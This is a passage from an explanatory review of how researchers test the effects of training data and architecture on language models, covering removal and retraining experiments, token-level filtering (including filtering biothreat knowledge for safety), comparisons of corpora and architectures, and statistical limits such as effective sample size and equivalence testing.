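Partial matches predict influence better. Each handwritten rule combines several conditions, and influential sentences met some of the structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences, for the 11 constructions where the team could make the comparison. One construction requires "themselves" to agree with a subject that contains a relative clause. The sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was influential for it and has the agreement but no relative clause. Testing whether partial structure causes the influence would require selecting sentences by structure alone and retraining without them.

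Some of the influential sentences did contain the construction. The rule for "those horses" covers only the nouns that BLiMP uses, so it missed a sentence with "those products". Dai and colleagues expect few such cases but didn't check a sample by hand.

The largest effects are the hardest to interpret. In five of the 15 constructions, removing the influential sentences left the models below 50%, and in the last row of the table they chose the wrong sentence 94% of the time. A model that had only lost its knowledge of the construction would have no obvious reason to be wrong so consistently. The removal seems to have changed which of several competing cues the models followed. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, where the models had never learned a construction well, the removal may only have shifted preferences about BLiMP's sentence templates. The drop from about 94% to 86% for "those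 horses" is smaller but is better evidence of lost knowledge.

Each retrained model also had the same starting parameters and data order as the model that had supplied the scores. Lee and colleagues found that rankings of individual blocks hardly agreed between runs, so someone would need to test whether sentences chosen with one model matter as much to a model with a different seed. Dai and colleagues' checks already took a lot of computation for such small models. They retrained 270 models, and all the training took about 5,700 hours on high-end graphics processors.

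### Deleting documents or ignoring tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) found influence scores far less useful for choosing whole documents to delete. They trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a billion tokens of OpenWebText and scored each document by its influence on the model's tendency to continue prompts with toxic text. Deleting the top-scoring tenth of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half the corpus reduced it by only 33% and raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text by 21%. Some of that rise probably came from training on so much less data, regardless of which documents were deleted.

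The documents were about 2,000 tokens long, so a document with one insult was mostly harmless text. Coalson and colleagues therefore scored individual tokens. They subtracted each token's influence on harmless continuations from its score, which largely cancelled out the high scores of common words. They also prioritized documents with many high-scoring tokens, and included the tokens on either side of each high-scoring token.

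Dai and colleagues' method already had similar advantages. It scored single sentences, and its margin compared two nearly identical sentences, which removes most of what they share. This may partly explain why deleting 2.5% of a corpus had a much larger effect in their study than deleting 10% had in the other.

Coalson and colleagues also penalised the model for predicting the flagged tokens, which made up 2% of the data, instead of deleting them. Matlin and colleagues describe the original failure as a mismatch of granularity, but granularity alone can't explain the much better final result. A test on the 410-million-parameter model shows how much the penalty contributed. Toxicity here is the highest score, from 0 to 1, among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts.

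| Training data and method | Toxicity |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.57 |
| Documents that a toxicity classifier flagged, replaced with clean text | 0.36 |
| Flagged tokens ignored | 0.30 |
| Flagged tokens penalised | 0.14 |

When the training program ignores a token, the model can still read it as context but isn't trained to predict it. Of Coalson and colleagues' token-level tests, this is the closest to removing the text, and it accounts for more than half of the total reduction. The penalty also trains the model against toxic words, which deletion would not do. A claim about how toxic the model would have been without this text should therefore rest on the figure of 0.30. That figure reflects the new scores and selection method as well as the smaller unit. In early experiments, taking the highest-scoring tokens had not worked.

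### Swapping whole corpora

Developers often choose between entire sources of text. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of training on different registers, which are kinds of text such as news, instructions or song lyrics. They used a classifier to sort English web pages by register, then trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens from each of 12 categories, with the same architecture and training settings.

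On average across nine benchmarks, the models trained on descriptions and on instructions did well, and the model trained on news did badly. The model trained on reviews, opinion blogs and other opinionated text came fourth of the 12. But results differed greatly between tests. The model trained on instructions was one of the best at physical common sense and one of the worst on MMLU. The models trained on narratives and on opinions did well on SocialIQA, the test for which Matlin and colleagues' attribution scores had pointed to book-club questions. No model gained more than about 3 points on SocialIQA during training, though, which is too little for a firm ranking.

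Myntti and colleagues then trained on mixes with equal parts of several categories, where adding one category reduces the share of the others. Adding discussion forums to a mix of five categories reduced each of the original five from 20% of the text to 16.7%, and the average score fell. The team can't tell whether the forum posts did harm or merely replaced better text. The result for opinionated text is easier to interpret. Adding it to a mix of three categories cut each of them from a third to a quarter, and the average still rose considerably, so on these benchmarks it helped more than the text it replaced. Each mix had only one training run, so small differences between mixes are weak evidence.

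In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) compared two corpora, the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the BabyLM 2026 corpus, which includes speech to children, dialogue and simple Wikipedia articles. They repeated the comparison with 10 million or 37 million words of each corpus, several architectures and two seeds. Some of the small models learned only from the text, while others, called distilled models, also learned to imitate the predictions of larger models trained on the same corpus.

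Training on BabyLM gave better results than training on *Britannica* in all 20 comparisons on BLiMP, but *Britannica* did better in 18 of 20 on Entity Tracking, which tests whether a model can follow, for example, which objects are in which box after a series of moves. No single quality ranking of the two corpora fits both tests. The size of the difference on Entity Tracking depends heavily on how the models learned, as the figures for one seed and 10 million words show.

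| Small model | Corpus | BLiMP (%) | Entity Tracking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | *Britannica* | 64.7 | 37.1 |
| Distilled | BabyLM | 71.8 | 14.8 |
| Not distilled | *Britannica* | 63.0 | 26.1 |
| Not distilled | BabyLM | 69.9 | 23.1 |

The distilled BabyLM model scored below the 20% expected from guessing on Entity Tracking, which accounts for part of the 22-point gap. Without distillation the gap was 3 points, and with the other seed it was 6.5 points in favour of BabyLM. The advantage on BLiMP hardly varied.

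The amount of training also differed, even though the corpora were matched by word count. Vaira and colleagues gave each corpus its own tokenizer, and BabyLM's millions of short documents added many boundary markers, so BabyLM produced 1.37 times as many tokens as *Britannica*. When they retrained four BabyLM models for the same number of steps as their *Britannica* counterparts, all four kept their advantage on BLiMP. The *Britannica* models stayed ahead on Entity Tracking in three of the four comparisons.

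The study is evidence about the effect of replacing one of these corpora with the other in small models. Vaira and colleagues point out that it can't show which property of the text was responsible. The average document has 1,089 words in the 10-million-word *Britannica* sample and 9 in the BabyLM sample, and the two also differ in vocabulary, sentence length and subject matter. To test whether document length was responsible, a researcher could cut the encyclopaedia into short pieces, shuffle them and train again.

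### One association in different wordings

Correlations between frequency and accuracy don't show whether a model benefits from repetition or from the variety that usually comes with it. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) held the amount of text about an association constant and changed the wording.

They first tested whether performance correlated with how often the corpus stated a feature plainly, as in "airplanes are fast". They used 199 pairs of a category and a feature, checking, for example, whether models treat airplanes as fast, red airplanes as fast too, and airplanes with broken engines as possibly not fast. Pythia and Olmo 3 did slightly worse on pairs that the corpus stated plainly more often, but the correlations were between −0.04 and −0.14, and none was statistically significant.

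They then trained 68-million-parameter models on simple children's stories and, at regular intervals, added text about two invented facts, that "valins" are poor and "pezzdens" are fast. Some models saw only plain statements of each fact. Others saw only individual examples, only exceptions, or only sentences whose context strengthened or weakened the association. The rest saw a mixture of all these.

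The model trained on plain repetition learned the association well but rarely adjusted it to context. It kept the association in 90% of tests where the prompt added an irrelevant detail. When the prompt added a context that should strengthen the association, the feature became more likely than in the plain statement in only 3% of tests. For the model trained on sentences with a relevant context, the figures were 35% and 62%. The model trained on the mixture did best overall, passing 51% of the tests, compared with 47% for repetition alone.

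Mun and colleagues' confidence intervals describe variation between checkpoints of the same run but not between seeds, so the mixture's 4-point advantage could be luck. Luck is much less likely to explain the difference between 3% and 62%. The experiment used two invented facts and very small models, so it is only a first indication that wording matters when the amount of text is fixed.

### From small models to large ones

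Nearly all these experiments used small models, because every altered corpus needs its own training run. There is some reason to expect the results to carry over to larger models. Dai and colleagues cite *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry, 2025), which found that training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways.

*DataDecide* measures how often a small experiment leads to the right choice of corpus. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, using three random seeds for each combination of 25 corpora and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For models below 1 billion parameters, they stopped the runs with the second and third seeds after a quarter of the planned computation. Some corpora differ by one deliberate change, such as the removal of code or Reddit posts from Dolma, while others, such as C4 and DCLM, differ in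 many ways.

DataDecide ranked 25 corpora by the average benchmark scores of models with 150 million parameters trained on them. For about 80% of the 300 pairs of corpora, the one that ranked higher also gave better results at 1 billion parameters, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of compute.

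Predictability also varies by benchmark. It takes very little computation to predict which corpus will lead to better results on ARC Easy, a set of science questions, but SocialIQA is hard to predict at every size. Small retraining experiments would therefore be a poor test of claims about social reasoning that rest on SocialIQA.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object to using the same training settings for every corpus in these comparisons. Researchers do this to make the comparisons fair, but the best settings depend on the corpus. Using a 125-million-parameter GPT-2, they compared DCLM with a version from which they had removed more repeated text. DCLM did better at one common learning rate, and the other version did better at a slightly higher one.

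They explain this with a single training step. At learning rate η, the loss on validation text changes by approximately

−ηa + ½η²b

where a measures how well the direction of the step suits the validation text and b measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Suppose corpus A has a = 3 and b = 40, and corpus B has a = 2 and b = 10. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.028 and B by about 0.020. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.10 and B by 0.15, so B now looks better.

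Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, where the curvature hardly matters. They tested this on 23 corpora, comparing the small models' rankings of the corpora with those of a larger GPT-2 whose settings they had tuned for each corpus. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at the usual learning rates and rose above 0.92 for all three small architectures at the lower rates.

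They also criticise *DataDecide* for using the same settings for every corpus at a given size. Its results may partly reflect which corpora suit those settings. The effect of swapping corpora under fixed settings is still real, but a developer who will tune the settings needs to know which corpus is best after tuning.

The largest models in this study also had only about 1 billion parameters, and the proof covers a much simpler kind of model. Wang and colleagues note that at very low learning rates, the ranking mainly reflects how closely a corpus resembles the validation text. The method might therefore miss text that supports an ability only late in training, although it also improved predictions on most of the benchmarks they tried.

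### Filtering out a dangerous ability

Filtering training data for safety is a removal experiment with a practical purpose. A low test score is only weak evidence that the filtering worked, because a model can have an ability without showing it. Matlin and colleagues point out that behaviour suppressed by unlearning can return when the model trains on independent facts. A more informative test is therefore to train the finished model on the missing subject and measure how quickly the ability appears.

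*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, includes such a test. Their filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far better than models given existing safeguards after pretraining. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, so their ability to reason with it came from other text.

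Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens. Both could weaken medical ability by the same amount, but removing tokens did less damage to the models' other abilities. This is probably because, as in Coalson and colleagues' work on toxicity, a document on an unwanted subject also contains plenty of useful text.

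The effect grew with model size. For the largest models, a model trained on token-filtered data would need about 7,000 times as much computation to do as well on medical text as an unfiltered one. A small experiment would have shown the correct direction of the effect but greatly underestimated its size. Rathi and Radford also found that, with enough pretraining, filtering works even when some tokens are mislabelled, and that developers can still align a filtered model on medical topics.

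These results look very different from those for grammar, where models can often learn a construction after developers remove every sentence that contains it. This is probably because other sentences share parts of the construction's structure, while few texts outside medicine state the dose of a drug. Filtering should therefore work best for abilities that consist mainly of specific facts. It is less certain to work for general skills, such as planning an experiment, because a model can learn much of these skills from text on harmless subjects that no filter would flag.

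### Using the order of the training data

When retraining costs too much, the order of the data in a single run can sometimes provide a comparison. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used this idea to measure how much training on a passage improves a model's prediction of that same passage. Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from economics. It compares the improvement on passages that the model has just trained on with the improvement over the same period on passages it hasn't seen yet:

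effect = (after − before, trained passages) − (after − before, unseen passages)

Suppose the average log-probability per token rises from −3.20 to −3.05 on passages the model trained on and from −3.20 to −3.15 on unseen ones. The 0.05 rise on the unseen passages comes from general progress. Subtracting it from the 0.15 rise on the trained passages gives an estimated effect of 0.10 from training on them.

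The estimate is correct only if the two groups would have improved equally without the training. This is plausible for Pythia because its developers shuffled the corpus, so the order of the passages was random. In Pythia, Lesci and colleagues found that larger models memorised more strongly and for longer, and that trends in smaller models helped to predict memorisation in larger ones. The method needs only saved checkpoints and a record of the data order.

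This method is harder to apply to a general ability. If a batch contains a clear explanation of multiplication, the model may improve on arithmetic passages it hasn't seen as well as on the explanation. Subtracting the improvement on unseen passages then removes the benefit the researcher wants to measure. A researcher could instead compare test scores on a subject that enters training at a known step with scores on other subjects. But developers who add mathematics late in training, for instance, choose that moment deliberately and often change the learning rate as well, so scores on mathematics and history might have diverged even without the new text.

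## What comparisons of a few architectures can support

Researchers who vary the training corpus usually keep the architecture fixed. Others train several architectures on the same text and check whether the models behave alike. If they do, it may seem that the data or the training task, rather than the architecture, is responsible for the behaviour. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, for example, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen suggest that next-word prediction may be the largest factor, and perhaps the decisive one, behind the training phases that a transformer, Mamba and RWKV all went through.

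This argument generalises from three architectures to all architectures. It then attributes the result to one feature the models shared, although the 18 models trained side by side also shared a corpus. A study that varies both the data and the architecture can provide stronger evidence.

### One curve for Llama and Mamba

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, varied both. They measured each model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Both losses fall during training, so a model's checkpoints trace a curve on a graph of one against the other. The team fitted each curve with

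L_test = K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are estimates of the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus could reach, and K and κ set the curve's slope and shape. Suppose K is 1.2, κ is 1, E_text is 2 and E_test is 3. When a model's text loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5, its test loss then falls from 4.2 to 3.6. Extra training moves a model along its curve, while a change that puts models on a new curve alters the test loss they have at a given text loss.

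The team trained Llama (a transformer) and Mamba models with up to 420 million parameters on three corpora: C4, FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), and a version of the Pile without copyrighted text. Adding public models gave them over 6,000 checkpoints. They compared models that differed in one factor at a time and measured the area between the resulting curves, using bits per byte so that models with different tokenizers were comparable.

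| What changed | Area between the new curve and the baseline |
|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Context length | 0.02 |
| Optimiser settings | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the areas over a range of 2 bits per byte, so the average gap was about 0.11 for the corpus and 0.01 for the architecture. They conclude that the data determines the curve, and that developers can choose an architecture for its efficiency. They also argue that other architectures would be unlikely to change the result, because Llama, GPT and Mamba cover the main designs well.

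The large effect of the corpus is convincing for these models, although part of it comes from how the team drew the graphs. The horizontal axis is the loss on FineWeb-Edu, which favors models trained on FineWeb-Edu. The results were similar with the loss on C4 instead, but that favors models trained on C4 in the same way. The effect also depends on how much the corpora differ. Removing duplicates from the Pile moved the curve only slightly.

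The evidence on architecture is less complete. The team could not train every combination of corpus, tokenizer and architecture, and some public models had too few checkpoints to fit a curve. Some public Llama models fell clearly off the curve of the team's own Llama models, although both were trained on the same corpus. The team suspects that weight tying (using the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict them) caused the difference, but did not test this. If so, a small design detail can matter more than replacing Llama with Mamba.

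Averages hide larger differences on single tests. These are the losses of the largest models after about 8 billion tokens:

| Corpus | ARC Easy, Llama | ARC Easy, Mamba | MMLU, Llama | MMLU, Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 5.73 | 5.27 | 2.24 | 2.14 |
| The Pile | 5.96 | 6.07 | 4.46 | 4.51 |
| C4 | 6.25 | 6.34 | 5.33 | 5.04 |

On MMLU, the corpus matters far more than the architecture. On ARC Easy, replacing Llama with Mamba on FineWeb-Edu lowers the loss by 0.46, almost as much as training Llama on FineWeb-Edu instead of C4 (0.52). Both FineWeb-Edu models had a loss of 2.90 on FineWeb-Edu text, so the ARC Easy gap between them doesn't come from one being better trained. The gap could be chance, since each figure comes from one checkpoint and Mamba did slightly worse than Llama when trained on the other two corpora.

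### What 1,314 checkpoints count for

Thousands of checkpoints sound like a lot of evidence. The models that Michaelov, Levy and Bergen trained provide 1,314, from three architectures with six seeds each and 73 checkpoints per run. But checkpoints of one architecture resemble each other, so each new one adds little information about architectures in general. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview many people in each of a few villages, and they calculate an effective sample size:

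n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of observations, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. The formula follows from the variance of a group's average, which is σ²/m when the m observations are independent. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Each architecture has 438 checkpoints. Nobody has measured ρ for them, but suppose it is 0.9. Then

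n_eff = 1,314 / (1 + 437 × 0.9) ≈ 3.3

Doubling the number of seeds would leave the effective sample size at 3.3, because it can never exceed 3/0.9. Adding a fourth architecture would raise it to 4.4. Checkpoints from different stages of training aren't really repeated measurements of one thing, but counting the 18 runs instead of the checkpoints gives 18 / (1 + 5 × 0.9), also about 3.3.

A lower ρ would help, but not by much unless it were very low. At 0.5, the effective number is 6. If architectures hardly differed, ρ would be close to zero and the checkpoints would count for far more. But the comparison is meant to find out whether architectures differ, and three of them give only a crude estimate of how much they vary.

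Extra seeds are instead useful for finding out how one design behaves. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, retested a report that a model needs 33% fewer tokens of ordinary text if it first trains on strings of matching brackets. That figure came from a single run. They tried 48 combinations of natural language, tokenizer and bracket language on their smallest models, with three seeds for each. In 22 of the 48, the brackets helped with some seeds and hurt with others. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen used six seeds per architecture, which protects their results against this kind of error.

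Models released by different companies aren't fully independent either. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) treats repeated tests of one model as repeated measurements of a single subject. It also notes that different models share corpora and post-training methods, and that some were distilled from the same models.

### If three architectures agree

Suppose a share q of all architectures are exceptions to some pattern, and a researcher tests k architectures chosen at random. The chance that all k follow the pattern is (1 − q)^k. With three architectures, this chance is still 5% when q is 0.63. So if all three follow the pattern, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 63% of architectures are exceptions.

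| Architectures tested, all agreeing | Largest share of exceptions not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |

It takes 29 architectures to bring the limit below 10%. The limit is only a maximum, so there may be no exceptions. A theoretical argument can support a general claim even when there are too few cases to do so. Any model that can't yet use context gets the lowest loss by matching word frequencies, whatever its design. This is a better reason to expect the first phase of training in every architecture than the fact that it appeared in three.

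The calculation also assumes a random sample, but there is no list of possible architectures to draw one from. Researchers choose designs that are well known and already work about as well as transformers. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen compared three architectures, using small models that shared a task, a tokenizer and an optimiser. Two of the architectures, Mamba and RWKV, also process text in a similar way. Models this similar might agree even if a more varied set would not.

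What counts as one architecture is also unclear. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on pieces of code that repeatedly change the values of variables, then tested whether the models knew a final value. A recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet was almost perfect after 128 changes, while a transformer's accuracy fell quickly. When the team altered the recurrent design so that an update could shrink part of its memory but no longer reverse its sign, accuracy dropped to 22%. A researcher who had tested only the altered version would have concluded that recurrent models can't do the task.

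*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models do worse than smaller ones on certain questions, and describes this pattern as architecture-independent because it appears in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral model families. The agreement across families suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on one developer's training recipe, but it is weak evidence about other architectures because all four families are transformers.

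### Matched and unmatched models

Another weakness of comparing released models is that they differ in much more than architecture. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) compared five encoders, which read a whole passage at once, with five decoders, which predict the next token. They looked for the layers where properties of words, such as frequency or emotional tone, were easiest to read from the activations. In both groups, these layers came earlier for properties such as frequency than for emotional and sensory properties, but their exact positions were more similar within each group than between the groups.

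Tikhomirova and Wulff acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effects of architecture from those of training, including post-training. Size is also a confounder, since the largest encoder has 570 million parameters and the smallest decoder has 14 billion. Any of these factors could explain the difference between the groups. The shared ordering is somewhat easier to interpret because it appeared despite these differences, though the rank correlation between some pairs of models was only a little above 0.3.

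Merrill and colleagues came much closer to changing only the architecture. Their 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid follows Olmo 3's design but replaces attention with Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of the layers. They trained it on nearly the same data as Olmo 3, with nearly the same settings. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. Architecture can therefore greatly affect how fast a model learns, which the curves in *LLMs on the Line* don't measure.

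After pretraining, the hybrid was better at mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but worse at code (17.1 against 19.6). It led in both after a further training stage, but that stage used a larger batch size and slightly different data, so the comparison is less controlled. Each model also had only one full training run. The team therefore trained smaller transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models with the same data and optimiser settings.

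Training every architecture with the same settings can still favour one of them, just as it can favour one corpus, and small models are especially sensitive to the choice of settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. They needed to try 256 settings at each size to get an accurate relation between size and loss, and saw no relation with 16 or fewer.

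### Finding no difference is not showing equality

With a standard deviation of 2 points between runs and three runs of each architecture, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 1.6 points, as it was for two corpora. If the averages differ by 0.5 points, the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −2.7 to 3.7. The difference isn't statistically significant, but one architecture could easily be 3 points better than the other.

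To show that the two architectures are equivalent, the researcher has to state in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then show that the true difference lies within that margin. With a margin of 1 point, the usual test requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to fall between −1 and 1. Even if the architectures were exactly equal, the researcher would need about 70 runs of each to have an 80% chance of passing. A study with few runs can therefore rarely show equivalence, even though it can easily fail to find a difference.

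Merrill and colleagues' smaller models show why the distinction matters. The team fitted each architecture's loss with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The exponents α and β describe how quickly more parameters and more data help. The team calls the exponents statistically indistinguishable between architectures, but the intervals were wide. The estimates of β were 0.213 for the transformer and 0.219 for the hybrid. That looks like nothing, but with 5.5 trillion tokens a difference of 0.006 changes the last term by about 19%.

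The team then set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture and refitted the other parameters. B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the intervals didn't overlap. The hybrid's 12% advantage depends on the exponents being equal, which the first fit hadn't established. The full-size run is separate evidence that the hybrid learns more from each token.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported the size of the difference between architectures, which is more useful than a non-significant test, though they didn't state a margin. The gap of 0.01 bits per byte is small compared with the effect of changing the corpus, but it is an average, in which differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

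In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared a transformer with a purely recurrent model, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on matched data. Late in training, the two had about the same average loss. But on tokens that completed a five-token sequence from earlier in the text, the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher, which means it gave the correct token about 10 to 18% less probability. Its lower loss on nouns, verbs and other content words that didn't repeat an earlier sequence offset this difference. Attention lets a transformer look back at the earlier passage, while a recurrent model has to fit everything it may need into a summary of fixed size.

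This also affects how to read the correlation of at least 0.93 between the word predictions of Michaelov, Levy and Bergen's three architectures. The test words came from single sentences, which rarely repeat a long sequence, so the test included few of the words on which these architectures are most likely to differ.

### Models that leave the curve

*LLMs on the Line* implies that two models with the same training data and the same text loss should do about equally well on other tests, whatever their architecture. Several studies have since compared architectures it didn't include.

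Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained many such models on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, error rates fell with training loss regardless of how many experts each token skipped, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues would predict.

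The prediction failed on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Adding experts kept lowering the training loss, but beyond a certain point it raised the loss on GSM8K answers. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token were more accurate. Changing the learning rate or the initial parameters had similar effects, so optimiser settings can matter too. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) likewise found that performance on most kinds of task followed pretraining loss at any level of sparsity, but that models with fewer idle parameters did better on reading comprehension.

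*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared looped and ordinary transformers trained on 250 billion tokens of the Pile. A looped transformer passes the text through the same few layers several times, so it has fewer parameters than an ordinary one that does the same amount of computation. Compared with ordinary models that did the same computation, the looped models had a worse loss and did worse on tasks that depend on memory, but they came close on reasoning tasks and sometimes did better. Since the data was the same, the architecture must have changed how much reasoning ability came with a given loss.

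Olmo Hybrid may be another exception. It needed 35% fewer tokens to match Olmo 3's loss on web text, but 49% fewer to match its accuracy on MMLU. It therefore reached Olmo 3's accuracy while its loss was still higher, which would not happen if loss and accuracy were related in the same way in both models. This is only suggestive, because there was one run of each model and accuracy fluctuates between checkpoints. The evidence is clearer for retrieval from the prompt. *Retrievit* (2026) reports that Mamba models were worse than a transformer at finding sequences in their input, even with a larger memory, while some hybrids were better than the transformer.

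These results contradict the expectation in *LLMs on the Line* that other architectures would hardly matter. They are consistent with its measurements, because its benchmarks, including HellaSwag, mostly test common sense and school knowledge. The corpus may largely fix the curve for HellaSwag, while the amount of computation per token also affects the curve for problems that take several steps.

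Lourie and colleagues still assume that models with equal pretraining loss on the same data have equal capabilities. They therefore use pretraining loss to compare places to put the normalisation layers in a transformer. This is a reasonable shortcut for a change this small, but it would be riskier for choosing between a transformer and a looped or mixture-of-experts model to solve mathematics problems.

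### What one more architecture can settle

A few architectures are enough to refute a claim that something is impossible or unique. A single Mamba model that passes through n-gram phases would disprove the claim that only models with attention do so, and Michaelov, Levy and Bergen found these phases in six Mamba models and six RWKV models. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that one suitable model can show that language models are able to do something, but that a claim about all of them needs much more evidence, partly because the models train on similar data or on each other's output.

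A matched comparison also gives a usable estimate for the designs it includes. A developer choosing between Llama and Mamba at 400 million parameters can rely on Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that the choice of corpus will affect average benchmark loss more than the choice of architecture. The developer couldn't learn this from Liu and colleagues' table of 92 released models, because every model in it is a transformer.

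A pattern found in two or three architectures is a hypothesis about all the others, and the most informative way to test it is to choose a design in which it seems likely to fail. Another recurrent model similar to Mamba would add little, whereas a looped transformer would be a harder test of the three phases. Testing whether next-word prediction is the decisive factor requires changing the task as well. A researcher could train one architecture on OpenWebText twice, once to predict the next word and once to fill in blanks as BERT does, and see whether the n-gram phases appear in both runs.
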